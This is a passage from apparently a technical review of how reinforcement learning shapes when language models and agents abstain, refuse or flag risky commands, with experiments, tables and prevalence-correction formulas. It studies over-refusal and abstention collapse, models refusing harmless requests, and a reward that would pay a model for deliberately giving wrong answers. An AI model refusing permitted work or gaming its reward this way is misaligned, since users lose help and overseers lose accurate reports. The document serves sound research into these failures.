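Normalisation probably explains much of this. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) shows that a tiny difference in reward within an otherwise uniform group produces the same normalised scores as a large one. Zhang's team sampled five responses per question. If four are wrong and one abstains, the abstention gets the same large boost whether it earned −0.9 or 0. If it earned exactly −1, the same as a wrong answer, it gets no boost.

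In groups of five with one abstention, an abstention reward of −0.9 makes abstaining the better choice, after normalisation, whenever an answer has less than about a 30% chance of being right. In groups with four abstentions, the threshold is 50% for any abstention reward between −1 and 1. The developer's settings of 5%, 25%, 50% and 75% therefore produce thresholds that are closer together than intended, and these become identical as abstention becomes common. Zhang and colleagues offer a different explanation, the vanishing gradients that Che's team described. The two explanations are compatible, and training the same copies without the division would show how much each contributes.

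There is also evidence that the model abstained more often than its reward justified. Zhang and colleagues trained another copy for accuracy alone and used a separate confidence estimate to choose which of its answers to keep. When the share of PopQA questions this copy answered rose from 19% to 37%, about 39% of the additional answers were right. Those answers were worth giving at a threshold of 25%, but the copy trained with an abstention reward of −0.5 declined most of the questions at that level. Part of the difference may be that the copy trained for accuracy gave better answers.

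### KARL and the abstention trap

*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar failure, which it calls the abstention trap, with the common rewards of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong one. Early in training, most of the groups of responses from which the models learned anything about abstaining contained only wrong answers and abstentions. Abstaining always scores above average in such a group, so the models learned to abstain before they had learned to answer better. With 64 questions per batch, Llama-3.1-8B soon abstained on everything and stopped learning. Accuracy also fell early on with larger batches, but less severely.

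Their remedy makes the reward for abstaining depend on the other responses in the group. If at least one is right, they treat the question as within the model's ability, and abstaining loses 1 point. If none is right, abstaining earns 1 point. In the first stage of training, half of the questions use this reward and the other half give 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, which removes the pressure to abstain. In the second stage, all questions use the new reward.

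These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions. The last column scores each model with a penalty of 1.

| Training | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Points per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | −17 |
| +1 for right, 0 otherwise | 56.3% | 0% | 43.7% | 13 |
| +1, 0 and −1 | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 23 |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 26 |

KARL gave 7.8 more right answers and 5.2 more wrong ones per 100 questions than the ordinary three-valued reward. That is an improvement only if a wrong answer loses less than 1.5 points. With Qwen2.5-7B, the ordinary reward did better, earning about 7 points per 100 questions compared with 2 for KARL. The model it produced abstained on 83% of the questions, as a model caught in the trap would, but the few answers it gave were mostly right. Gao's team prefer KARL here because they use a different measure of reliability,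 which penalizes frequent abstention.

KARL's reward also implies a threshold that depends on how many responses are sampled per question. In a group of eight, suppose the other seven responses all attempt the question and each has a chance q of being right. Abstaining earns 1 if all seven fail, so before normalisation it has a higher expected reward than answering when (1 − q)^7 exceeds q, which happens when q is below about 20%. The threshold is 32% for groups of four and 13% for groups of 16. In line with this, the model abstained on 57% of questions with groups of four and 41% with groups of eight, but the rate did not fall further with groups of 16.

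Normalisation adds a further shift to rewards of this kind. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) studied a bonus for varied answers, which also depends on the other responses in the group. Dividing by the standard deviation moved the probability at which training settles by up to 0.19, and 9-billion-parameter models ended training within 0.01 of the predicted values.

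A rule that accepts one success in eight tries is unsuitable for risky actions. If a command caused damage in seven tries and worked in the eighth, KARL's reward would penalise the agent for asking.

The first stage can also train the model never to abstain, as happened when Gao's team used only the simple reward in that stage. The second stage couldn't bring abstention back, because the model never sampled an abstention for the new reward to reinforce. An agent trained first to complete tasks, and only later to escalate, could have the same problem.

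### Rewards that follow difficulty

Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, adjust the reward for abstaining to the difficulty of each question. They estimate p, the model's chance of being right, from the non-abstaining attempts in the group. They argue that the reward for abstaining should be 1 − 2p, which is 1 on a question the model always gets wrong and −1 on one it always gets right.

Putting this reward directly into GRPO lowered accuracy by 0.8 points. On hard questions, a higher reward for abstaining raises the group's average, which leaves the rare right answers with a smaller advantage. Pan's team therefore normalise the ordinary three-valued rewards first, then add 1 − 2p to the abstentions' scores.

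This adjustment strengthens the learning signal but doesn't change what the model should learn. If the model has probability p of being correct, answering earns 2p − 1 on average, which is less than abstaining earns when p is below 50%. Rewards of +1, 0 and −1 already imply this threshold. A question's difficulty should only affect which side of the threshold it falls on, although Pan's team criticise the fixed threshold for ignoring difficulty.

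The measured gains are small. TIAR beat the ordinary reward on 17 of 31 test sets, which is about what chance would give. When Pan's team varied the weight of the adjustment, 0.3 made results clearly worse than no adjustment, while 0.5 and 1.0 did not. They ran each version only once, so this odd pattern may just reflect variation between runs. The method also can't help a model that has collapsed, because a group with no attempts provides no estimate of p.

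*UCPO* (2026) goes further and scores abstentions separately from right and wrong answers. It aims to prevent the opposite distortion, in which a group full of right answers gives a negative score to abstentions that reflect real uncertainty. In Zhang's comparison, UCPO's models still varied from answering 15% of questions to answering 74%, and they were wrong on 32% of the questions they answered. Accuracy training followed by a separate confidence filter gave wrong answers 23% of the time when the same number of questions were answered.

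### Why TruthRL did not collapse

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is the most prominent success with a three-valued reward. It used GRPO, including the division by the standard deviation, with rewards of +1, 0 and −1. When Llama-3.1-8B could consult retrieved documents, this training cut its wrong answers on the CRAG test from 43.5% to 19.4% and raised its right answers from 48.8% to 56.6%. The model also learned to abstain more in groups where every attempt failed and less in groups that contained a right answer, whereas a collapsing model would have abstained more in both.

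Che and colleagues don't think TruthRL contradicts their theory. TruthRL's penalty is already 1, so replacing it with an effective penalty of 1 changes nothing. They also suggest that answering everything may not have lost points on TruthRL's data, particularly with retrieved documents, and warn that a rising reward doesn't rule out a collapse, because the reward also rises during a collapse.

The published figures support the second point for the runs with retrieval. Before training, Llama was right on 53% of the CRAG questions it attempted, just above the break-even point of 50%. Without retrieval, it was right on only 47% and Qwen2.5-7B on 39%, so the condition for collapse was probably met. After training without retrieval, Qwen abstained on about 66% of CRAG questions and 91% of the harder MuSiQue questions. Even its few answers on MuSiQue were wrong more often than right, so under its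 reward it should have abstained more.

It therefore seems that training can, but won't always, collapse into total abstention when answering everything loses points. *KARL* supports this, because the same reward and data led to total abstention only with the smallest batches. The Reinforced Hesitation results also fit the condition, since those models stopped answering at a penalty of 20 but not at 5. A model that is right 85% of the time loses heavily by answering everything at a penalty of 20 and gains slightly at 5.

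The condition is common, at least on difficult questions. In 2025, only three of more than 36 leading models scored above zero on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. Che and colleagues infer that training the others on such questions would begin with a drift towards abstention. Their inference assumes that the models abstain whenever their confidence falls below a sharp cut-off, and many may not. Che and colleagues propose leaving abstention out of training, teaching the model to report its confidence instead, and applying the threshold only at deployment.

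TruthRL's success is also weak evidence about agents that need a low risk threshold. The two distortions caused by normalisation don't show up at its penalty of 1, but an agent trained with a penalty of 99 would be exposed to both.

### Signs of collapse in training logs

A developer can detect a collapse early, but not from the usual reward curve alone. A model that answers only when the expected reward for answering is positive should average more than zero, as long as some questions meet that condition. An average reward that climbs from below and levels off just under zero is therefore suspicious. In Che's experiments, two of the three 1.5B runs followed this pattern, and the third collapsed too quickly to show a trend.

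| What to log | If the model is learning a threshold | If it is collapsing |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | Rises above zero | Levels off just below zero |
| Abstention on easy and hard cases | Rises on hard cases, stays low on easy ones | Rises on both |
| Groups in which every response abstains | Mostly hard cases | Nearly all cases |
| Gradients from the reward and the KL penalty | The reward gradient stays well above zero | Both fall towards zero together |
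| Forced answers to questions it declines | Usually below the threshold for answering | Often well above it |

The third row changes quickly near the end. If the model answers one time in a thousand, 99.2% of groups of eight contain only abstentions, and the model learns nothing from those groups. The KL divergence is a poor warning sign, because it can stay at about 2 even when the model has stopped answering completely. Averages over all questions can also mislead, so it helps to keep a fixed set of easy cases and look at the whole range of answer probabilities on it.

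If the abstention rate barely changes when the developer changes the penalty, but does change with the number of responses per group, normalisation is probably distorting the penalty. With DAPO's resampling, a strong enough KL penalty can also hold a model at an answer rate of about one over the group size, so the developer should also vary its coefficient β and see whether the rate changes.

Forcing an answer is the most direct of these checks because it shows whether a model can't answer or has just stopped answering. For the server agent, this means running the escalated commands on a disposable copy of the system and counting how many cause damage.

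## How the share of risky cases in training moves the threshold

The rewards set how probable a risk must be before an agent should flag it, but the strength of evidence needed to reach that probability also depends on how common risky cases are. An agent trained by reinforcement learning learns this frequency from its training cases. If few of them are risky, training will make it flag less, and if none are, flagging can only lower its reward. Many training sets contain no risky cases because developers choose problems whose answers a program can check.

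### Training only on answerable problems

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four small models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, all of them solvable. In every prompt, they told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. After training, the models hardly ever gave that reply. On a set of word problems that have no answer, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused to answer 30% before training and 8% afterwards.

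They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions. Another model wrote these, for example by deleting a necessary fact. Solving a solvable problem or refusing an unanswerable one earned 1, and anything else earned 0. The table compares models trained with and without the unanswerable problems. Accuracy is the average over five tests of solvable problems.

| Model | Unanswerable problems refused | Accuracy on solvable problems |
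|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 73% | 53% → 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% → 90% | 53% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 75% | 34% → 32% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 1% | 49% → 47% |

Training made little difference to any of the models when 1% of the training problems were unanswerable. The smallest model refused about 90% of unanswerable problems only once their share in training reached 30%. Larger shares lowered accuracy further. When half of the training problems were unanswerable, Llama refused 98% of unanswerable problems, but its accuracy on solvable ones fell from about 36% to 25%.

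Under this reward, refusing scores higher when the odds that a problem is unanswerable exceed the model's chance of solving it if it is answerable. Those odds are zero in a training set with only answerable problems. Ceasing to refuse is therefore the correct response to the data, and a better learning algorithm would not prevent it.

Song and colleagues don't report how often the models refused solvable problems, so we can't tell whether the lost accuracy comes from needless refusals. The same omission weakens their most striking result. After training on mathematics alone, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 99% of factual questions that have no answer, which they take as a sign that it had learned to recognise the limits of its knowledge. But a model that refused nearly every factual question would have scored just as well. Some training labels were also wrong, since human reviewers accepted only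 87% of a sample of the altered problems.

The effect of a given share also depends on the model's earlier training. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained an agent that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. When unanswerable questions made up 0%, 10%, 20% and 30% of the training questions, the agent refused 0.5%, 6%, 29% and 52% of ordinary test questions. But when the same model had first imitated 5,000 successful searches by a stronger model, it refused only 1.8% of questions at the 30% share. The imitation phase probably left the model refusing so rarely that later training had almost no refusals to reinforce.

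A refusal rate of 52% can be worthwhile, even though it looks like over-asking. The agent with this rate gave about 17 fewer right answers per 100 questions than the agent trained on no unanswerable questions, but also about 35 fewer wrong ones. If a right answer earns 1 point, that is an improvement whenever a wrong answer loses more than about half a point.

### Adding a penalty for needless refusals

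In *Abstain-R1*, Zhai, Liang and Kang (2026) used a larger share of unanswerable questions, about 30%, and tried to limit the side effects through the reward. They first trained a 3-billion-parameter model to imitate written examples, then trained it with GRPO. The reward subtracted 1 point for refusing an answerable question and gave 0.3 for refusing an unanswerable one, plus 0.7 if the model correctly identified what was missing. They also reported refusals on both kinds of question, so d' and c can be calculated. A higher c here means the model is less likely to refuse.

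| Version | Unanswerable refused | Answerable refused | Answerable right | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9% | 19% | 49% | −0.4 | 1.1 |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 4% | 0.5% | 68% | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| Trained on the mix, no penalty for needless refusals | 82% | 36% | 46% | 1.3 | −0.3 |
| Trained on the mix, penalty of 1 | 68% | 20% | 57% | 1.3 | 0.2 |

Before training, the model refused answerable questions more often than unanswerable ones, so the final version's gain comes from more than a change of threshold. The trained versions, however, differ mainly in the criterion, c. Leaving out the unanswerable questions raised c by about 2 and lowered d' by 0.4. Adding one point to the penalty raised c by 0.5, when the ideal change was about 0.7, and left d' unchanged. The training mix had a larger effect than the penalty, but removing every unanswerable question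 is also a much more drastic change.

### Helpfulness training after safety training

Developers usually train in stages, so a later stage could undo a threshold that an earlier one set. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) tested this on ToolEmu, a set of 144 simulated tasks. Most of the requests are legitimate but carry some risk. In one, a user asks to increase a patient's metformin dose without giving the new dose. Qwen 2.5 7B guessed 1,500 mg and overwrote an existing order, but after safety training it asked for the dose.

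Plaut used direct preference optimization instead of reinforcement learning, training models on pairs of recorded attempts to favour the better one. Four models were trained first for safety and then for helpfulness. On average, they kept 84% of the safety gain, measured against models trained for helpfulness alone. Models trained in the opposite order kept only 4–11% of the helpfulness gain.

This is weak evidence about the effect of the share of risky cases, because both stages used the same tasks and only the scoring changed. The scoring may also explain why the agents kept asking. Plaut kept only pairs of attempts whose scores differed by at least 2 on a scale from 0 to 3. An agent that stopped and offered the user clear options typically scored 2 for helpfulness, while one that completed the task unsafely scored 3. A pair that differed by only 1 point would be excluded, so the helpfulness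 stage seldom taught the models that acting was better than asking. A later stage with only harmless tasks, and rewards only for finishing them, would be closer to the conditions in which refusals disappeared in Song and colleagues' experiment.

### Reporting bugs with proof

The experiment closest to flagging comes from Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*. Their models inspect short Python programs, half of them correct and half with one planted bug. A model can pass a program or report it as buggy. A report must include an input on which the program fails, and a checker tries that input. The rewards are:

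| | Model reports a bug | Model passes the program |
|---|---|---|
| **Program is buggy** | r if the checker confirms it, otherwise 0 | 0.3 |
| **Program is correct** | 0 | 0.3 |

Approving a buggy program earns the same reward as approving a correct one, as would happen if the available tests missed the bug. An agent's reward has the same flaw when nobody notices the damage the agent does. The main difference is that an agent flagging risk can rarely prove that a command would have caused harm.

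The payoff ratio is the average reward for reporting a buggy program divided by the reward for passing it. When the ratio is below 1, passing earns a higher average reward even if the program is certainly buggy. Before this training, 73.5% of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's reports on buggy programs contained a valid input, so with r = 0.51 its payoff ratio is 0.735 × 0.51 / 0.3 = 1.25.

A ratio above 1 is not enough to make reporting grow from the start. Bottman and Oblomkov derive an approximate condition for a training step to make the model report more buggy programs:

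payoff ratio > 1 + s × (W_correct / W_buggy)

The added term accounts for the effect of correct programs, where reports earn no reward. W_correct is the sum of h(1 − h) over the correct programs, where h is the model's probability of reporting each one, and W_buggy is the same sum over the buggy programs. A program has the most weight when the model reports it half the time, and it has no weight when the model always gives the same verdict, because GRPO then has no differing verdicts to compare.

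The factor s measures how far an update on correct programs shifts the verdict on buggy ones, relative to an update on buggy programs. It would be 0 if the model judged the two kinds independently. Bottman and Oblomkov measured 0.89 for the coder and 0.99 for a second model, Phi-3.5-mini, so updates on one kind carried over almost fully to the other. The pull was therefore close to 1. The condition also gives more weight to the success rate on programs where the model is undecided, and its proofs fail more often on those programs. Reporting should rise from the start only if the simple payoff ratio is above about 2.1.

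### The early dip and the ceiling

At a ratio of 1.25, the share of buggy programs the coder reported fell from 66% before training to 26% after 10 steps and zero after 30. Meanwhile, it learned to pass every correct program. Correct programs then stopped producing updates, so they no longer pushed the coder away from reporting, and the advantage of reporting real bugs made its reporting rise again. By step 100 it reported 39% of buggy programs and was still improving.

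A model that maximised this reward would report a program when the probability of a bug exceeded one divided by the payoff ratio. The table compares the best criterion for each run, which follows from this rule, with the criterion at the end of training.

| Model | Payoff ratio | Buggy programs reported | Correct programs passed | Actual c | Best c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder | 1.25 | 39% | 97% | 1.1 | 0.9 |
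| Coder | 2 | 74% | 79% | 0.1 | 0 |
| Coder | 3 | 93% | 45% | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| Phi | 1.25 | 49% | 94% | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi | 1.6 | 58% | 86% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Phi | 2 | 66% | 78% | 0.2 | 0 |
| Phi | 3 | 87% | 52% | −0.5 | −0.6 |

The match is close, especially compared with the dot experiment, where people moved their criteria less than half as far as the payoffs justified. At ratios of 0.95 and below, where the best policy is never to report, both models almost stopped reporting. These are single runs, and some had not settled when training ended. Bottman and Oblomkov also left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so the result may not hold for standard GRPO.

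Bottman and Oblomkov describe a ceiling at a ratio of about 2.2. Above it, the updates from buggy programs outweigh those from correct programs, and the model starts to report correct programs as well. At a ratio of 3, the coder reported 55% of correct programs and Phi 48%. They conclude that increasing the reward for honest reports eventually makes the model worse. The increase does make false reports more common, but this is mostly due to the reward itself. A ratio of 3 implies a threshold of 33%, which, at the two models' sensitivities, would produce false reports on 44% and 50% of correct programs even if training worked perfectly.

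### Training on buggy programs alone

Bottman and Oblomkov also trained the coder at a ratio of 1.25 on buggy programs alone, which removes the pull. The dip disappeared, and the coder reported 92% of buggy programs after 10 steps and all of them after 20. But the share of correct programs it passed fell from 80% to 42%, then to 2%, and reached zero after 30 steps. The coder trained on the even mix with the same rewards ended up passing 97% of correct programs.

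This result comes from one short run, but it follows from the rewards. If every program is buggy, reporting always gets a higher reward, so training doesn't reward the model for continuing to distinguish good programs from bad.

*PreciseCoder* (2026) found a milder drift in code-repair models whose training set also contained no correct programs. Training a 4-billion-parameter model with a reward based only on unit tests reduced the share of correct programs it left unchanged from 31% to 19%. A reward designed for more faithful repairs raised the share to 48% with the same kind of training set. A one-sided mix therefore doesn't have to produce needless flags if the reward discourages needless changes.

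### The race between improving and giving up

When the payoff ratio starts slightly below 1, each training step shifts the model towards passing, so it reports less often. But the checker rewards only valid proofs, so the remaining reports also get better. Reporting recovers if the success rate rises enough to lift the ratio above 1 while the model still reports often, and dies out otherwise.

Bottman and Oblomkov studied this race on a logic task with a similar structure. The model could claim without proof that a conclusion followed from some rules, or prove that it didn't. In all four runs with a starting ratio of 0.95, the share of correct reports fell to between 6% and 48%, then recovered to 68–85%. The proofs' success rate rose from 77% to about 87%, which raised the ratio to 1.06 or slightly more.

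A comparison experiment replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded reports at random, at the model's starting success rate. The average reward was the same at first, but better proofs did not increase it. In nine matched pairs of runs that started below 1, all nine lottery runs collapsed, while five of the checker runs survived, two collapsed and two ended in between. The recoveries therefore depended on the model getting better at proving its reports. But every run that started at 0.80 or below collapsed.

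Training moved the collapsed models' criterion but preserved most of their ability to tell the cases apart (their sensitivity). Before training, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activations. In ten models that later collapsed, the same classifier still correctly ranked a random pair of cases, one of each kind, 92–99% of the time.

They suggest starting with a generous reward for reports and lowering it once the model's proofs have improved enough for the ratio to stay above 1. On a harder version of the logic task, models trained from the start at a ratio of 0.92 fell to 4–15% correct reports and ended at 20–47%. Models first trained with rewards only for proven answers never fell below 67% correct reports after moving to the same payoffs, and ended at 78–82%. By then their success rate had risen from 66% to 77%, so their ratio was 1.07.

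### What the formula predicts for rare risks

Bottman and Oblomkov trained only on an even mix of correct and buggy programs and on buggy programs alone, so the figures below for 10% and 1% buggy programs are extrapolations. They are based on the assumptions that s stays the same and that the model starts out equally undecided about a typical program of each kind. W_correct / W_buggy then grows in proportion to the odds against a bug, reaching 9 times its even-mix value at 10% and 99 times at 1%.

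| Share of buggy programs | Ratio needed for reporting to rise from the start | Ceiling | Reward r this requires for the coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (measured s and W) | about 2.1 | about 2.2 | 0.9 |
| 10% (extrapolated) | about 10 | about 11 | 4 |
| 1% (extrapolated) | about 100 | 106–112 | 42 |

The required ratio is close to one divided by the prevalence of risky cases because s is close to 1. When an update shifts the verdict on all programs together, the model at first learns as if every program had the average risk.

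When half of the programs were buggy, a ratio of 3 led the models to report about half of the correct programs. With 10% buggy programs, the same ratio should make reporting fall. Reporting could recover later, as it did after the dip at a ratio of 1.25, but fewer buggy programs would be available to bring it back. Each training step used 64 programs with eight responses to each. If only 1% of programs were buggy, about half of the steps would contain no buggy program. Once the model reported only 1% of buggy programs, it would correctly report one about once every 20 steps, compared with two or three times per step in an even mix. Reporting would probably die out in a run of ordinary length.

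Even a full recovery would leave few reports when risky cases are rare. For a model with a d' of 1.4 and a payoff ratio of 3, the best criterion catches 88% of buggy programs at 50% prevalence, 35% at 10% and 2% at 1%. The model therefore drifts towards flagging less often as risks become rarer in training, and more often as they become more common. Flagging less often counts as under-asking only if a miss does more harm than the reward reflects, which is likely for an agent that can delete a database.

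### Comparison with human screeners

Screeners who get trial-level feedback also become more reluctant to report targets when targets are rare. In both settings, most corrections come from harmless cases, where the only possible mistake is a false alarm. The criterion rises, while sensitivity changes much less. The comparison also fits the findings that bursts of frequent targets made baggage screeners more willing to report a weapon, and that novices kept a strict criterion after blast cells became common again.

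A human screener who gets feedback learns about every miss, and each one is a reason to flag more readily. A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a buggy program if none of its sampled responses flag it. Once the model has stopped flagging altogether, training on more risky cases won't make it start again.

People and trained agents also adjust over different spans of time. People in the blood-cell study judged a few hundred images and moved their criterion less than a third as far as they should have. The coder had about 50,000 scored responses in 100 steps and came close to the best criterion. After training, an agent whose weights no longer change keeps its learned tendency, while people keep adjusting, so the effect of a burst wears off within a few dozen images.

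### Enriching the training mix

If only one command in a thousand is risky, an agent trained on ordinary work will rarely see a risky one. Developers can include a larger share of risky cases in training than the agent will meet in use. This gives the agent enough examples to learn from, but also lowers its criterion for flagging.

Suppose the coder trained at a ratio of 2 is given 10,000 programs, 1% of them buggy. If its criterion doesn't change, it reports 74 of the 100 buggy programs and about 2,080 of the correct ones, so 3.4% of its reports are right. A checker could discard the false reports because their proofs would fail. An agent that flags risky commands usually has no such checker, so all of its false alarms would reach a person.

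A developer can compensate for a larger share of risky cases by reducing the error penalty. Raising the share from 1% to 50% multiplies the odds of risk by 99. The server agent therefore needs the same criterion with an even mix and λ = 1 as with a 1% mix and λ = 99. With a d' of 2, that criterion is 0.

If the developer raises the share of risky cases in training but leaves λ at 99, the best criterion in training becomes −2.3. An agent that learned this criterion would escalate 90% of harmless commands at deployment. At 1% prevalence, the total loss would be about 9,000e per 10,000 commands, compared with 3,240e at the right criterion. Acting on every command in that training set would also lose 49 points per command on average, which is one of the conditions for the agent to collapse into total abstention. The developer can instead leave the trained agent as it is and correct for prevalence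 at deployment.

Training that concentrates on cases to refuse can make a model refuse many harmless requests too. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, without reinforcement learning, on examples of the model refusing harmful political requests. The model's refusal rate rose from 9% to 85% on such requests, but it also rose from 2% to 74% on harmless requests in a separate test.

Adding harmless cases does not necessarily reduce over-asking. In Bottman and Oblomkov's formula, a case affects the balance only while the model's verdict on it still varies. Thousands of obviously safe commands would have little effect once the server agent reliably ran them, so a training set that is 99% harmless could act like a much more even mix of harmless and risky cases. Harmless cases that resemble risky ones, such as deleting a directory that has a working backup, are the most likely to limit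 over-asking.

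## Setting the threshold at deployment and checking it as prevalence changes

A developer can train an agent to report a probability of risk for every command, rather than to escalate, and have ordinary code compare that probability with the threshold. The threshold can then vary from command to command, and the developer can change it without retraining the agent. The code can also correct for risky cases being far more common in the training set than in deployment. Most of the evidence again comes from models that answer or decline factual questions.

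### Training a report instead of a decision

Che and colleagues propose this design to avoid the collapse into total abstention. During training, the model has to answer every question and also report b, its confidence that the answer is right. It earns

reward = w × Y + 1 − (Y − b)²

where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and w is the weight on being right. The squared term, known as the Brier score, makes honesty the best policy on average. A model that is right 70% of the time earns most by reporting 70%. Because the model gives a report every time, the learning signal doesn't fade as it does when a model stops answering.

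The weight w is necessary because a reward for honest reports alone can make a model worse. Suppose w is 0 and the model has a 30% chance of answering a hard question correctly. If it tries to answer and reports 30%, it earns 0.79 on average. If it deliberately gives a wrong answer and reports 0%, it earns 1. Che and colleagues show that any w above 1 removes this incentive, and they used 2. The honest attempt then earns 1.39 on average, while the deliberate error still earns 1. A server agent scored only on its risk reports would have a similar incentive to propose commands whose risk is obvious, so it also needs a reward for resolving tickets.

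They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B this way on the mix of questions that had earlier made it stop answering. Coverage, the share of questions on which its confidence cleared the threshold, rose from 47% to about 80%. Accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the average squared error of its confidence reports fell from 0.27 to 0.22. Reporting 50% every time would give an error of 0.25, so these reports were still poor. A single run with a 7B model reached 98% coverage, 94% accuracy and an error of 0.05.

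Che and colleagues measured both models' confidence with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to a model's internal activations after it has read the question, rather than having the models state it in words. They cite evidence that a model's stated confidence reflects its commitment to an answer more than the answer's correctness. An agent that writes "3% risk" in its log may therefore do worse than these results suggest. A developer who rents access to a model through an interface usually can't fit a probe.

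### Filtering answers after training

Zhang and colleagues train a model only to answer correctly, then use a separate filter to withhold doubtful answers. One of their filters samples several answers and checks whether they agree in meaning. Another is a probe trained on answers already marked right or wrong.

Besides UCPO, they compared this method with two other abstention training methods, each time setting the filter to answer the same share of questions. With the probe, the error rate among the answers given was 8.1 percentage points lower than with R-Tuning (which trains models to imitate examples of "I don't know") and 1.5 points lower than with TruthRL. The advantage over TruthRL came entirely from one of the three models, Qwen3-8B. On the other two, TruthRL did slightly better on average.

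TruthRL's success seems to come mainly from better answers, not from better choices about which answers to withhold. The original model would have got about 84% of the questions TruthRL declined wrong. A filter that checked the original model's answers for agreement did about as well, at 85%. The filter also has an adjustable threshold, whereas retraining TruthRL with different rewards hardly changed how often it answered. Adding a filter to a model already trained to abstain helps less, because the filter can withhold more answers but can't recover those the model declines to give.

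Zhang and colleagues chose thresholds to produce a given answer rate. An agent has a harder task if its threshold is based on how bad each kind of error would be, because its probabilities must then be correct. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) tested this with Qwen3-14B in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*. They trained a selector on 8,000 of the model's answers, marked right or wrong, and used 500 more questions to convert its scores into probabilities. The selector released an answer only if the estimated probability that the answer was right exceeded 65% in one test and 85% in another.

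On TriviaQA, the source of its training questions, the selector answered 31% of questions and got 14.5% of those wrong. A filter based on the original model's own confidence, calibrated on the same 500 questions, answered 20% and got 23% of those wrong. Twelve reinforcement learning runs that trained the model to abstain gave inconclusive results and took 24 hours of computing, compared with two hours for three selector runs.

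Terven and colleagues then applied the selector, with its calibration unchanged, to another set of questions, NQ-Open. Of the answers released, 46% were wrong at the 65% threshold and 34% at the 85% threshold. Never answering would have scored higher at both thresholds. Strict grading explains part of these poor results. A person reviewed a sample of answers from both datasets and found that 40 of the 62 the automatic grader had marked wrong were correct. With those corrections, the selector's average score on NQ-Open was close to zero, the score for never answering. The selector still ranked right answers above wrong ones better than the original filter did, so the transfer harmed its calibration more than its ranking.

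### Correcting reports for a new prevalence

An agent trained on an even mix of risky and harmless commands learns to report probabilities that are correct for that mix. If risky commands are much rarer at work, the reports are too high. Bayes' rule gives the correction:

corrected odds = reported odds × (odds of risk at work / odds of risk in training)

Odds are p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that a command is risky. If half of the training commands were risky, the training odds are 1. If 1% of commands are risky in deployment, the odds there are 1/99, so the odds of each reported probability are multiplied by 1/99. A reported probability of 0.5 has odds of 1, which become 1/99, or a probability of 1%. A reported probability of 0.9 has odds of 9, which become 9/99, or a probability of about 8%.

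| Agent's report | Meaning at 10% prevalence | Meaning at 1% | Meaning at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.2% | 0.11% | 0.01% |
| 0.50 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 50% | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 50% | 9% |

With a probability threshold of 1%, the server agent should escalate reports above about 0.08 at 10% prevalence, above 0.5 at 1%, and above 0.91 at 0.1%. Code can apply these cut-offs without changing the model. If it does, the developer should keep the prevalence out of the prompt. Otherwise the agent may also adjust its reports for prevalence, and most of the post-trained models that Laubrock tested adjusted too far when they did this.

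*Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) describes a case where prevalence rises. A bank's model routes customer messages and passes a message to a person when its confidence is below 90%. Normally one message in ten is a complaint, but after an outage four in ten are. The odds of a complaint have risen sixfold, so a message that the model rates as 90% likely to be something else now has a 40% chance of being a complaint. Without correcting the model's confidence for the new prevalence, the bank would route that message automatically.

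The formula assumes that risky and harmless commands each look the same as they did in training and that only their shares have changed. It also assumes that the reports were right for the training mix. Iqbal and colleagues tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a list of options. On a hate-speech dataset, Jev gave its answer a probability of at least 90% for 45% of the posts, but only 67% of those answers were right. For the models they tested, errors like this mattered more than the changes in prevalence they simulated. Those changes were moderate, though, and a move from 50% to 1% would matter far more than they did.

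A reported probability of exactly zero is especially dangerous, because zero odds stay at zero whatever the correction. Jev gave zero probability to the right label on 0.4–7% of examples, depending on the dataset, and its interface rounds to two decimals. A developer who wants a threshold of 0.1% needs more than two decimals, and should treat a zero as "below the smallest reportable risk".

A model that never trained on the task has no training prevalence to put in the formula, so Iqbal and colleagues used its average reported probability on a development set instead. This correction reduced Jev's calibration error by 2.7 points on financial news and 1.8 points on hate speech, where its errors were largest. Recalibrating on labelled examples reduced the error much more.

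### Estimating prevalence from the agent's flags

The correction needs the prevalence at work, which nobody may know. If the agent's hit rate H and false-alarm rate F are known from a test, the share of commands it flags gives an estimate:

prevalence = (share flagged − F) / (H − F)

With H at 84% and F at 16%, if an agent flags 16.7% of commands, about 1% of all commands are risky, and if it flags 19.4%, about 5% are. Statisticians call this way of estimating the risky share from the flag rate the Rogan–Gladen correction. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) found in simulations that this kind of estimate stays unbiased when the share of positive cases differs between the test and later use, provided the error rates stay the same.

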